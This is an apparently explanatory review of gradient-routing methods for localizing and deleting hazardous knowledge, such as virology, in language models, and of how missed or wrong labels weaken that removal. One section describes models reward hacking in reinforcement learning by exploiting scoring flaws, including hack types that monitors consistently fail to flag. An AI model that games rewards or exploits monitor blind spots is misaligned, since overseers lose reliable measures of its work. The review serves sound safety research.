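E₁ is the core and the other E's are the modules. The switch mᵢ is 1 if Eᵢ is active and 0 otherwise, and m₁ is always 1. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, each module was a tenth as wide as the core. The shared parameters are the core and everything outside the feedforward layers, such as attention and embeddings.

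The label of a batch determines what happens in training.

- A batch from a special domain, such as virology, uses the core and that domain's module. It always updates the module, but updates the shared parameters only with a set probability, called "auxiliary spread" in the paper and the sharing probability here.
- A general batch uses the core and updates all the shared parameters. With a second probability, called core robustness, a randomly chosen module also takes part and learns.
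- An unlabelled batch uses and updates the core and all the modules.

The core robustness setting is needed because the finished model has to handle general text with its modules on or off. At a setting of 0, the model in the children's story experiment had a compute ratio of 0.98 on general stories with all modules removed, but 0.87 with one module active. Between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. At a setting of 1, the core had never processed general text alone, and its ratio without modules fell to 0.79. SGTM's confident retain pool prevents the same problem by training the shared parameters with the removable ones switched off.

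An immunology paper mislabeled as virology always trains the virology module and sometimes the shared parameters too. Deleting the module therefore removes only part of what the model learned from the paper.

A virology paper mislabelled as general text always updates the shared parameters. With four modules and a core robustness of 0.2, however, the virology module is active in only 0.2/4 = 5% of general batches, so it has little chance to learn from the paper. If the same paper is unlabelled, the virology module is always active. Roland and colleagues explain that this lets the relevant module learn from a batch even though nobody knows which module is relevant.

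Training on unlabelled batches worked well only after a change to the architecture. The core shrank to 95% of the baseline's feedforward width and each of the four modules to 1.25%, so that together they matched the baseline's width.

An implementation mistake can have the same effect as a wrong label. Large training runs often split a batch into smaller pieces, add up their gradients and update the parameters once. If a virology piece and a general piece share an update, the general text can also train the virology module. Roland and colleagues prevent this by using a copy of a module's weights that receives no gradients whenever that module should not learn.

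In a simpler approach, every piece of an update had to follow the same routing. Allowing different routings within an update raised the compute ratio on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 in models of 200 million parameters, and barely changed the forget ratio, which went from 0.70 to 0.69. Each version was run once.

A zero gradient may not freeze a weight, because AdamW, a common algorithm for updating weights, also moves them according to earlier gradients and shrinks them slightly at each step. Following Shilov and colleagues, GRAM gives each set of parameters its own copy of AdamW, so the training program can skip a set's update entirely.

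*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied the expand, route, ablate procedure to adapters (small sets of added weights) on frozen pretrained models. The models had up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its outputs) and up to 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning.

### Strict or loose isolation

The developer has to decide how much the shared parameters may learn from labelled forget data. Under strict isolation, they learn nothing from it. Loose isolation allows some learning, which helps the full model learn the concept, but the model may then keep more of the concept after ablation.

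Roland and colleagues measured this trade-off on children's stories by varying GRAM's sharing probability while keeping core robustness at 0.5.

| Compute ratio on | Sharing probability 0 | Sharing probability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Retained special topics | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Removed topics | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Removed topics after fine-tuning on them | 0.78 | 0.97 |

All four ratios rise together, so no setting is best for everything. At a setting of 0, the model does worse on removed topics than the filtered models, which scored 0.78. This is probably as much because the model is weaker overall as because removal works better, since its ratio on general stories is also lower. At a setting of 1, labelled stories always update the shared parameters, yet deleting a module still lowers the ratio on its topic to 0.89. So using a separate module in the forward pass localizes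 some knowledge even when no gradient is blocked, but fine-tuning then recovers almost all of it.

The recommended range is 0.3 to 0.5. At 0.5, half of the correctly labelled forget batches update the shared parameters. In the invented corpus, about 4.9 million virology documents would update them, 25 times as many as the 200,000 that the labels missed. GRAM used 0.5 in the 800-million-parameter experiment and still removed about as much knowledge as filtering. The shared parameters seem to learn much less about the concept from a document when the right module is active, as expected from the explanation of absorption.

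SGTM's default setting is much stricter, because labelled biology articles never update the shared parameters. After ablation, the SGTM model had a compute penalty of 99% on biology, slightly more than the 95% for a model trained without the labelled biology articles. But the SGTM model's penalty was already 85% before ablation, probably because the labelled articles could train only 1.7% of its parameters.

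Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser setting that let biology articles update the embeddings and the shared part of W₂. The penalty on biology before ablation fell to 30%, and the penalty after ablation was still 88%. The full model performed almost as well as the baseline on other subjects, with a 3% penalty on related sciences and a 1% improvement on general topics. But this setting had four times as many removable feedforward neurons and a larger retain pool for general topics, so the improvement cannot be credited to looser isolation alone.

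The right setting depends on which versions of the model the developer plans to use. If only the ablated version will be released, it doesn't matter that the full model is bad at biology. A developer who wants to offer the full version to vetted virologists needs looser isolation. NULLs, the design with separate neurons for each source, isolates knowledge even more loosely because every document updates its shared backbone.

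Strict isolation makes false alarms more harmful because wrongly marked documents do not update the shared parameters at all. In the invented corpus, this would affect almost 10 million useful documents, while a sharing probability of 0.5 would let about half of them update the shared parameters. Strict isolation does nothing to keep the 200,000 missed documents out of the shared parameters, because it applies only to marked documents.

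### Why uncertain documents need their own pool

With only two pools, the developer has to treat a doubtful document, such as a review of vaccine research, as either forget data or retain data. The table shows what SGTM would do in each case and what the third pool changes.

| What the document teaches | Pool | What the model learns | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget data | Forget | Only the removable parameters learn it | The knowledge is gone |
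| Forget data | Uncertain | All parameters can learn it, but absorption favours the removable ones | Some of the knowledge may remain |
| Forget data | Retain | Only the shared parameters learn it | The knowledge remains |
| Retain data | Forget | Only the removable parameters learn it | The knowledge is gone unless other documents teach it |
| Retain data | Uncertain | All parameters can learn it | Most of the knowledge should remain |
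| Retain data | Retain | Only the shared parameters learn it | The knowledge remains |

The worst mistake for a safeguard is to put a forget document in the retain pool. The removable parameters are off during training on that pool, so absorption cannot happen, and the document does as much harm as one that a filter missed. In the uncertain pool, absorption can still happen, and the document's useful content isn't forced into parameters that the developer will delete.

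General text in the third pool can update the removable parameters, and the model can come to rely on them. This may contribute to SGTM's 5% compute penalty on general knowledge after ablation. The pool protects against misses only if the labelled forget data has trained the removable parameters on similar material.

Since the retain pool can be small, the developer can choose its documents selectively. A random 10% of the unmarked documents in the invented corpus would contain about 20,000 of the 200,000 missed virology documents. Suppose, as in the earlier audit example, that 90% of the misses are among the 1% of unmarked documents with the highest classifier scores. Excluding that 1% before drawing a pool of the same size would leave about 2,000 misses in it.

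Choosing only documents obviously unrelated to virology, such as recipes and football reports, might reduce the number further. But the shared parameters would then get little training on immunology on their own, and the model might get worse at immunology after ablation. A better retain pool would probably include some immunology papers that experts had checked.

Published tests provide little evidence about what happens when the retain pool contains errors. When Shilov and colleagues deliberately mislabelled Spanish stories in a mostly artificial test of language removal, they put every missed story in the uncertain pool and only English stories in the retain pool. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels in their test, but the remaining labels were correct. Only the Wikipedia experiment could have had forget data in the retain pool, because its 10% sample came from articles that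 a real classifier had labelled. Shilov and colleagues did not measure how much biology that sample contained.

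## What happens when labels are missing at random

The simplest way to test a method against label errors is to remove some correct labels at random. Each unlabelled document then resembles many labelled ones, so absorption is most likely to work in this setting. In three such experiments, localization removed more of the concept than filtering with the same labels did, though the reason is less certain.

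### Absorption and leakage

Cloud and colleagues use the word absorption for something they observed. When they routed only part of the data about a subject, the model's knowledge of the whole subject tended to end up in the same place. They think this happens because the removable parameters leave smaller errors on unlabelled text for the shared parameters to learn from. The observation could be right even if this explanation is wrong. To put a number on it, Shilov and colleagues define leakage by comparison with ordinary training. Suppose a localized model saw u unlabelled forget tokens during training and has a certain forget loss after ablation. The researchers train several ordinary models on the same retain data, adding a different amount of forget data each time, and look for the amount n that gives the same forget loss. Then

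$$\text{leakage} = \frac{n}{u}$$

The researchers cannot train a model for every possible n, so they estimate the missing values by drawing a straight line between the two nearest results. Filtering always has a leakage of 1, because a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on the forget data that the filter missed.

At a leakage of 0.01, the model can still have much more than 1% of the knowledge. Loss falls fastest over the first tokens of a new subject, so a model can learn much more from 1% of the tokens than 1% of what it would learn from all of them. Leakage also looks lower if ablation damages the model in general.

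### Forest stories with missing labels

Cloud and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests with the 28-million-parameter model from which they removed knowledge of stories about trees and forests. They trained on 400,000 stories, about 80,000 of them forget data, and varied the share of forget stories that were labelled. They treated unlabelled forget stories as retain data. For each share, they trained at least five models and measured how much removal raised the loss on correctly labelled test stories.

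Gradient routing beat filtering whenever some labels were missing. The blog post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* gives approximate values from the published chart. With half the forget stories labelled, the forget loss rose by about 0.5 under gradient routing and 0.3 under filtering. The typical probability of the correct next token therefore fell to about 61% of its earlier value under gradient routing and 74% under filtering. With a quarter labelled, the loss rose by about 0.25 under gradient routing and 0.15 under filtering.

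DEMix, which gives each domain its own expert, failed this test. Unless every forest story was labelled, deleting the forget expert lowered the model's loss on forest stories. The forget expert had trained only on the labelled forest stories, while the retain expert had trained on the unlabelled ones and a much larger set of other stories.

Deleting neurons could raise the loss without removing any knowledge, so Cloud and colleagues trained a control model with the same extra neurons but no routing. Deleting the extra neurons from this model had a negligible effect. They also worried about an "internal tug of war", in which the extra neurons may have learned only to compensate for the original neurons, which their method trained to predict words like "tree" less often. Deleting the extra neurons would then suppress a few words and leave the rest of the knowledge intact. Preliminary measurements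 did not support this, because the ablated model was worse than a model trained only on retain stories at predicting the other words in forest stories, and better at predicting the routed words.

The method also made the model worse at retain stories, and the decline grew with the amount of routed data. A reader of the blog post objected that this might lead a developer who cares mainly about performance to prefer filtering.

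### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model and a different concept. They had Claude 3 Haiku translate 466 million tokens of English children's stories into Spanish, which produced 718 million tokens. The Spanish text was the forget data. The model had 64 million parameters, and in each layer one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feedforward neurons were removable.

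With perfect labels, all the Spanish stories went into the forget pool of selective gradient masking (SGTM). A quarter of the English stories went into the confident retain pool and the rest into the unlabelled pool. The researchers simulated a 20% miss rate by moving a random 20% of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled pool. The filtered model trained on the same unlabelled stories but not on the labelled Spanish ones.

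Filtering lost effectiveness quickly once a few Spanish stories got through, while SGTM declined more slowly. At a miss rate of 1%, or about 7 million tokens, SGTM ended with almost the same Spanish loss as a perfect filter. Its English was slightly worse, at about the level the 99% filter had reached after 80% of training. But SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than filtering at any given English loss, so its weaker English does not explain the whole difference.

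At a miss rate of 20%, the SGTM model's training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which gives a leakage of about 0.007. For miss rates up to 40%, leakage in this model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02.

These values may be too low because of how Shilov and colleagues measured loss. Ablation can leave a model giving some tokens extremely low probabilities, which inflates the loss even if the model retains much of its Spanish knowledge. In their other comparisons, they corrected for this by training one number for each of the 50,257 tokens to raise or lower that token's probability in every context. They left this correction out of the leakage measurements to make models of different sizes easier to compare. SGTM still beat filtering on corrected losses at every miss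 rate above zero, so the advantage is real, but the corrected leakage is unknown.

Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues contrast this with research on data poisoning, which found that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as model size increases. If missed documents behave like poisoned ones, filters would have to be more accurate for larger models, whereas SGTM would tolerate more labeling errors.

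The trend is weaker evidence than it seems, because the denominator of leakage is the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens the model saw. The largest model trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest, so at the same miss rate it saw about eight times as many of these tokens. Its leakage would therefore be about eight times lower even if the shared parameters of both models had learned the equivalent of the same number of Spanish tokens.

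Spanish is also an unusually easy concept to localize. A few words distinguish it from English, whereas a virology paper shares most of its vocabulary with other medical papers. Spanish made up about 60% of all tokens, so even at a 40% miss rate the model had 431 million labelled Spanish tokens, nearly as many as all the English. Every Spanish story also had an English original, so the experiment tested removing a language rather than removing facts.

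### Adding random false alarms

Real classifiers make both kinds of error, so Shilov and colleagues also tested combinations of the two error rates. They used the same stories and fixed the confident retain pool at 10% of the English data. SGTM put falsely flagged English stories in its forget pool, while filtering discarded them.

SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than filtering at almost every combination with a miss rate above zero. Its lead was largest at miss rates between 20% and 60%. Filtering could match it when the miss rate was zero.

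For English, filtering was better over most of the grid, and its lead was largest when the labels were good. A developer with an excellent classifier therefore gives up the most by choosing SGTM and gains the least from it. But moving a real classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so the relevant comparison is between the points on the grid that the classifier can reach.

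Random false positives do little harm in this experiment, because children's stories are similar to one another and the model can learn nearly everything in a wrongly labeled English story from the remaining English stories.

### Half the labels removed from dual-use text

Roland and colleagues tested much rarer and more realistic forget data. They trained 400-million-parameter models on about 8 billion tokens of general text, plus roughly 20 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. They removed the labels from a random half of all the training data, including the general text.

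Their method, GRAM, kept every module active while training on the unlabelled half. The researchers compared it with filtering and with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small sets of trainable weights to a finished model. For LoRA, they trained the base model on general and unlabelled text, then trained a separate adapter on each labelled domain.

| Method, with half the labels | Compute ratio on removed domains | Compute ratio on general text |
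|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| LoRA | 0.85 | 0.99 |

After removal, the filtered model predicted the special domains as well as the baseline had after 85% of its training, although it had seen only half of their text. LoRA did no better because removing an adapter leaves the base model, which had learned the unlabelled virology text like any other. GRAM had a lower ratio on general text, but the difference is too small to explain the gap of 0.25 on removed domains. Each value is an average over three runs, with an uncertainty of only about 0.01 on the removed domains.

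This is the best evidence that absorption works for a rare concept, but GRAM trained on labelled special text at three or four times its share of the data, while LoRA trained on it at one or two times its share. The extra training could have specialized GRAM's modules sooner, and the experiment does not show how well GRAM would do without it.

The missing labels were also spread evenly, with about one labelled virology paper for every unlabelled one from the same source. A module therefore never had to learn a kind of text it had not been trained on. In a post about the work, Roland and colleagues name non-random label errors as a question for future research.

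### Removing biology with a real topic classifier

In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which scores each article on 64 topics. They labelled each article with only its highest-scoring topic and used the articles labelled as biology as the forget data. They didn't remove any labels on purpose, but the labels must have missed an unknown amount of biology in articles on other topics, such as medicine.

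They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the topics most likely to contain stray biology. All the 254-million-parameter models trained for the same number of steps, so in the filtered runs, more text on other subjects replaced the removed articles.

| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related sciences | Penalty on general topics |
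|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The table gives compute penalties, so a negative value is an improvement. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the strict filter. Its better trade-off between forget and retain loss also held when the forget topic was military and warfare.

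The gap between 95% and 99% may reflect a fivefold difference in remaining knowledge, but this is hard to confirm. The baseline would need 5% of its compute to match the weak filter and 1% to match SGTM. However, the smallest model used to fit the curve took about 1.8% of the compute of the largest, so the 1% figure lies just outside the range of the data.

SGTM's 38% penalty on related sciences could have two causes. The removable parameters may have absorbed the biology in medical articles, as intended. They may also have absorbed useful medicine that resembles biology. Absorption depends on what text has in common with the labelled examples, so the same process that absorbs missed biology articles can also absorb medical articles that the developer wants to keep.

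The weak filter had already removed most of the knowledge that loss can measure, so this experiment alone gives a developer little reason to switch. But Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models learn more from each example and could pick up dangerous knowledge from the few documents a filter misses. Their models were too small to score meaningfully on tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP. Like the other experiments here, this one measured how well a model predicts text, not whether it could help someone carry out a dangerous procedure.

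### Why the shared parameters learn so little

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of the bilingual model. They gave test stories to a version trained with perfect labels and computed the gradients without masking, as if the stories were unlabelled. To compare parameter sets of different sizes, they divided the size of each gradient by the size of the weights it would change.

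The gradients followed the pattern expected from absorption. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the removable parameters than in the shared ones, and English stories did the reverse. The removable parameters also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English.

The shared parameters fit the explanation less well. Their gradients from Spanish were only slightly smaller than those from English, yet they learned very little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. For example, updates from different stories can cancel out, so large gradients do not always produce much learning.

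Another weakness is that the removable parameters in this model had already specialized in Spanish through training with complete labels. When labels are missing, the model sees unlabelled Spanish from the first step, before any parameters have specialized in it, so the gradients of a fully trained model do not show which parameters learn Spanish first.

A toy model, not taken from any of these papers, can show how large an effect smaller prediction errors on unlabelled text have by themselves. Suppose predicting the forget data requires one feature, whose strength is the sum of contributions from r removable units and s shared units. All contributions start at zero, and the prediction is perfect when they add up to 1. Whenever a unit is allowed to learn, its contribution grows at a rate proportional to the remaining error.

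Removable units learn from every forget document. Shared units learn only from the unlabelled ones, a share m of the total, where m is the miss rate. If each removable unit ends up contributing a, each shared unit therefore contributes ma. Training stops when ra + sma = 1, so the part of the feature held by the shared units is

$$\frac{m\,s}{r + m\,s}$$

With equal numbers of shared and removable units and a miss rate of 20%, the shared units hold 17% of the feature. Under filtering they would hold all of it, so absorption helps a lot. But real models have far fewer removable units than shared ones. The next table applies the formula to the feedforward neurons of the four bilingual models, which each had 64 removable neurons per layer.

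| Model size | Shared neurons per removable neuron | Part of the feature in shared neurons at a 20% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 7 | 58% |
| 18 million | 15 | 75% |
| 34 million | 23 | 82% |
| 64 million | 31 | 86% |

The largest model's forget loss barely changed as the miss rate rose to 20%. If its shared parameters held 86% of every Spanish feature, the model would still predict Spanish well after ablation. The toy model also predicts that leakage rises with model size, but measured leakage fell. Smaller errors on unlabelled text therefore cannot be the only cause of the low leakage.

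Compounding might be part of the answer. A real neuron has incoming and outgoing weights, and each of them learns faster when the other is larger, so a small early lead can grow. Suppose each unit's contribution is the product of two such weights, which start out equal, and that every contribution starts at a small value ε. When a removable unit has reached a, a shared unit has reached

$$\varepsilon^{\,1-m}\, a^{\,m}$$

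With one removable unit, 31 shared ones and a miss rate of 20%, the shared part falls from 86% to 12% if ε is 0.001, and to 2% if ε is 0.0001. Because the result depends heavily on the starting value ε, it shows only that compounding could be strong enough. Compounding is consistent with the Wikipedia result that SGTM worked less well when labelled forget data could update the shared outgoing weights, since those updates would speed up the shared units. It does not explain the trend with model size, because adding shared units still increases their part.

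The confident retain pool may also contribute, because it trains the shared parameters to predict English with the removable ones switched off. After ablation, the model may therefore be biased towards English words even where it retains some knowledge of Spanish. This bias would look like successful removal in the uncorrected losses.

The toy model also leaves out the requirement, noted in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, that there be enough removable parameters to hold the knowledge. One commenter expected some of the knowledge to spread anyway, because gradients from unlabelled text pass back through the removable parameters into earlier shared layers.

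Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption but say they do not know whether direct investigation would support that explanation. One test would be to train two otherwise identical models on the same partly labelled data, but switch off the removable parameters in one of them whenever it trains on an unlabelled forget document. If leakage stayed low in that model, Cloud and colleagues' explanation would be wrong, because the removable parameters could not have reduced its errors on those documents.

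## When label errors are concentrated in one kind of text

Classifiers give similar scores to similar documents, so they tend to miss groups of similar documents together. For example, a list of English keywords misses nearly all Russian virology papers, even if it misses only 2% of virology papers overall. The tests with randomly missing labels don't cover this case, because every unlabelled document in them resembled many labelled ones.

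### What classifiers miss together

Errors may be concentrated in one subtopic, since training examples rarely cover every part of a concept. A classifier that learned virology from papers on human disease may overlook papers on plant viruses. Errors may also be concentrated in one language or dialect, as in the audits of web filters. A classifier trained on technical papers may miss the slang or code words that people sometimes use when they expect moderation. It may also miss text that teaches a concept without naming it, such as a general laboratory manual that never mentions viruses but covers skills a virologist needs.

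Suppose the virology in the invented web corpus consists of 50 subtopics with 200,000 documents each. An overall miss rate of 2% could then arise in two very different ways.

| | Random misses | One subtopic missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall miss rate | 2% | 2% |
| Missed tokens | 200 million | 200 million |
| Miss rate within the affected subtopic | 2% | 100% |
| Labelled tokens in that subtopic | 196 million | 0 |

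Both kinds of error weaken filtering. With random misses, the model trains on 4 million tokens about each subtopic, and with a systematic miss it trains on everything the corpus contains about one of them. Localization is supposed to do better than filtering because of absorption, but absorption requires labelled examples that resemble the missed text.

### Why absorption may fail

If no document containing a feature has a label, the miss rate m in the toy model of absorption is 1 for that feature, whatever the miss rate for the whole concept. With r removable units and s shared ones, the shared part is then

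$$\frac{s}{r+s}$$

With 31 shared units for every removable one, the figure is 97%. It is the same in the version of the model with compounding, because without labelled documents the removable units gain no early advantage.

A real subtopic is never completely new, though. Papers on plant viruses share a lot of vocabulary and background with papers on human viruses. Suppose that 70% of what a model needs to predict the missed subtopic also occurs in labelled text. Suppose also that the shared units hold 12% of this common part (the compounding result for a 20% miss rate) and 97% of the rest. The shared units would then hold about 37% of the total. Most of this would be specific to the subtopic, and may be what the developer wanted to remove.

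This would be easy to overlook in a test on the whole concept. If the missed subtopic makes up 2% of the test documents and the model's loss on those documents is 0.5 too low, the average loss is only 0.01 too low.

The missed documents may also enter the confident retain pool of selective gradient masking (SGTM), where absorption cannot happen. Excluding documents with high virology scores removes those the classifier narrowly missed, but not a subtopic it scores as low as unrelated text. Choosing only the lowest-scoring documents could even increase that subtopic's share of the pool.

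### One routed word

The best reason for optimism is a 2024 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who trained a 303-million-parameter model on educational web pages and applied gradient routing to a single token, "California". Each layer of the model passes on a long list of numbers for every token position. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient through all but one of these numbers in layers 6 to 18, so the model could learn the prediction in those layers only through that number.

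After training, they checked which tokens the reserved number promoted most. Variants of "California" came first, followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida", "Arizona", "Sacramento" and "Los". They had not routed any of these other place names. Increasing the number also made the model write about California.

This suggests that labels for one word can localize part of a wider concept, which is encouraging for text that uses code words. If a forum replaces a technical term with slang but uses the slang in the same kinds of sentences, the model may learn to treat the two words alike.

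But the experiment did not test removal. "Oregon" appears near the top of the list because the reserved number helps predict it, but the rest of the model may still help predict it too. The result is also a drawback for precise removal, because a developer who wanted to remove California would presumably want to keep Texas.

### A monitor that always misses the same behaviour

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* comes closest to testing systematic errors. In its reinforcement learning experiments, a model could earn reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring, which is called reward hacking. The monitors detected some forms of hacking but never detected others, and the paper contrasts these consistent misses with the random label errors in earlier work on gradient routing.

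GRAFT adds two adapters of equal size to each feedforward layer of a frozen model, one to keep and one to remove. It handles each attempt according to how the monitor classifies it.

- A flagged attempt updates only the removable adapter, at double strength.
- An unflagged attempt updates both adapters.
- Some additional attempts run with the removable adapter switched off and update only the adapter that stays. In the largest reinforcement learning experiment, these came from separate programming problems that offered no way to cheat.

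That experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles written as code. The monitor caught every hack of one type and none of the others.

| Training method | Attempts that hacked, all types |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | About 26%, all by unflagged methods |
| Both adapters, no routing, one deleted afterwards | About 22% |
| GRAFT, after deleting the removable adapter | 1.6% |

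Before the deletion, the GRAFT model used the flagged type of hack in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, it hacked less than the starting model and solved roughly 16 percentage points more puzzles when cheating was impossible.

This apparent success against a systematic blind spot came when there were almost no unflagged hacks to absorb. The flagged type already earned full reward, so GRAFT training put little pressure on the model to learn other types, and they never became common. In pretraining, the corpus is fixed, so the missed documents remain in it however well the model has learned the labelled ones.

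Six smaller experiments with a 135-million-parameter model are more informative. In some of them, the model kept producing unflagged hacks throughout training, yet deleting the removable adapter still left less hacking than any other method the researchers tried. After training with penalties or filtering, almost all of the model's remaining hacks were unflagged. The researchers also made the monitor randomly miss some of the hacks it could detect. GRAFT still led to less hacking than penalties did, and it often reduced hacking substantially even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the detectable hacks.

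In an addition task, answers earned extra reward for containing any of four filler words, one of which the monitor recognized. The method failed badly when the researchers reversed which words the monitor recognized, with the GRAFT model hacking about 60% of the time. Similar swaps in two other tasks mostly did no harm, which the researchers attribute to the monitor still detecting a large share of the hacks. In the addition task, about four fifths of the hacks before training contained the word that the original monitor recognized, so the swap probably left most of them unflagged. Although the flagged and unflagged words were near-synonyms with the same reward, this resemblance alone was not enough to make the method work.

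The removable adapter also affected tasks it was not trained on. On a different set of programming problems, the 8-billion-parameter model hacked 39.6% of the time with the adapter and 9.9% without it, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. Most of these hacks were of a kind that the original puzzles did not allow. But the adapter noticeably raised the hacking rate in only one of five tested prompt formats that differed more from the training format.

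There are two reasons to expect worse results for virology. First, the adapters were the same size, so the toy model would put half of an unlabelled feature in the part that stays, compared with 97% in a typical pretraining setup. Second, hacking is partly a general tendency, which one type of example may be enough to capture, whereas a model can't infer the contents of a missed paper on plant viruses from labelled papers on influenza.

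The study also doesn't establish the cause. It describes its evidence for absorption as weak, partly because gradient sizes in exploratory runs did not separate the two adapters as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found for Spanish and English. The study's 32-billion-parameter experiment doesn't test systematic errors, because its labels covered a random 20% of the hacking examples.

### Separating concepts in image models

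In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate forbidden concepts in text-to-image models. A picture of a rifle on sand also teaches a model about light, texture and composition, which the developer may want to keep. The researchers therefore used a language model to split each caption in two. For that picture, "an assault rifle" went to a removable branch of the network, and "a dark object resting on sand" went to a branch that stayed.

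They compared this with a simpler variant, inspired by Roland and colleagues, that gave forbidden images an extra feedforward module and did not split the captions. They trained the models on ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 classes, where they allowed 131 classes, mostly dogs, and treated the other 869 as forbidden.

| Model | Forbidden object recognized when requested | Realism of images for forbidden classes |
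|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 56% | 0.80 |
| Trained on allowed images only | 0% | 0.60 |
| Split captions, removable branch deleted | 0% | 0.54 |
| Extra module, deleted afterwards | 1% | 0.63 |

Sundara Rajan and colleagues conclude that the simpler strategy isolates forbidden knowledge less effectively. The difference in their table is small, though, and the extra module still removed nearly everything their classifier could recognize. The simpler strategy also seems to let forbidden images update all the shared parameters, so it is closer to the loosest setting of Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM, than to the recommended one.

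Another of their tests is more relevant to missed subtopics. They chose ten materials, such as bronze and algae, that were common in forbidden images and rare in allowed ones, and asked each model for images of dogs made of them. The model trained on everything scored 0.771 for similarity to a reference image, and the model trained only on allowed images scored 0.689. The extra-module model scored 0.727 after its module was removed, so it kept nearly half of the advantage from training on everything. Some of that may reflect better images in general. Still, it suggests that knowledge found mostly in forbidden images can end up in the shared parameters when the labels don't identify that knowledge, even though the images are labeled correctly.

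Splitting captions gives the developer more control over this, but it doesn't fix systematic misses. The language model can only separate a concept it recognizes. If it misses a forbidden object, the whole caption goes to the part of the network that the developer keeps.

The researchers did not vary the label errors, and their larger experiment shows why such errors can be hard to detect. A vision-language model labelled 12 million web images, and a model from the same family later checked whether the trained networks still produced forbidden concepts. If both models fail to recognize some kind of weapon, it will be missing from the labels and from the test results. The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues has the same weakness. The topic classifier that labelled the training articles also selected the biology articles for the test, so biology that it consistently misses would hardly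 affect the measured loss.

### Which gaps absorption might cover

Roland and colleagues expect absorption for unlabelled examples that are "similar" to labelled ones, but how similar they have to be is unknown. The researchers also leave the effect of non-random label errors as an open question. The table lists a reasoned guess for each kind of gap.

| What the labels miss | What it shares with labelled text | Expected absorption |
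|---|---|---|
| Code words | Sentence structure and context | Fairly good if people use the words in ordinary sentences |
| A subtopic | General vocabulary and background | Good for the background, poor for facts found only there |
| A language | Facts, but few words | Depends on how far the model uses the same features for both languages |
| Text that never names the concept | Possibly very little | Poor |

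A developer can't rely on absorption for the last three without testing it. Labelling even a few examples from a known gap should help, because m is then below 1 for the gap's features. However, results from the addition task suggest that a small share of labels may not be enough.

### Withholding the labels for one subtopic

A direct test would remove every label from one subtopic and measure how much knowledge of that subtopic remains after ablation. The cybersecurity text used by Roland and colleagues would suit this test well because it consists of research papers from three subject categories: security and cryptography, networking, and operating systems. The test could withhold the labels for networking.

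1. Train a localized model with all the networking papers unlabelled and the other labels intact.
2. Train a second localized model with the same number of cybersecurity labels missing, spread at random over the three categories.
3. Train a third with no networking papers at all. This shows how well a model can predict them from what it learned elsewhere.
4. Train several ordinary models on the general text plus different amounts of networking text, with no other cybersecurity papers.
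5. Ablate the localized models and measure their loss on held-out networking papers only.

The researchers would then calculate leakage as in the random tests, but from networking text alone. Suppose the first localized model's training data included 6 million unlabelled networking tokens and, after ablation, the model predicts networking papers as well as an ordinary model whose training data included 3 million networking tokens. Its leakage on networking is then 0.5, compared with 1 for filtering. If the model with randomly missing labels had a leakage of 0.02, most of the protection in the random tests would depend on having labels for every subtopic.

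The researchers need the third model because labelled security papers can also teach the shared parameters something about networks, especially when those papers update the shared parameters half the time, as in GRAM. If the third model already predicts networking papers as well as an ordinary model trained on 1 million tokens of them, only part of the 3 million can come from the missed papers. The researchers should also report the 3 million figure, because the ratio depends on how much unlabelled text the model saw.

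Repeating the test with each category withheld in turn would show whether leakage rises as the missed text becomes less like the labelled text. Putting the networking papers in the general or confident retain pool would show what happens when a classifier is confidently wrong. Restoring 1%, 5% and then 20% of the networking labels would show how many examples a developer needs to find after discovering a gap.

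The same design works for other kinds of gap in the labels. Translated papers could test labels that miss a language, and papers with technical terms replaced by invented words could test labels that miss coded vocabulary. Text that never names the concept is harder to test, because researchers would first have to show that it teaches the concept. They could do this by training ordinary models with and without the text and checking whether it improves predictions on labelled cybersecurity papers.

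## Estimating how much of the concept leaks

A developer can estimate how much of the concept will survive ablation from rough estimates of how much forget data the labels missed and how well the method absorbs that data. The result is the number of tokens of forget data an ordinary model would need to train on to learn as much about the concept as the ablated model retains. The calculation is simple, but the inputs are so uncertain that a realistic range can span a factor of a thousand.

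### Adding up the leaked tokens

Both miss rates and absorption vary with the kind of text, so the calculation handles each kind separately.

1. Divide the forget data into kinds that the labels or the method probably treat differently, such as English papers, forum posts and Russian papers.
2. For each kind k, estimate the number of tokens T and the miss rate m.
3. Choose a leakage λ for each kind. Filtering has a leakage of 1 for every kind.
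4. Multiply the three numbers for each kind and add up the results.

$$\text{leaked tokens} = \sum_k T_k\, m_k\, \lambda_k$$

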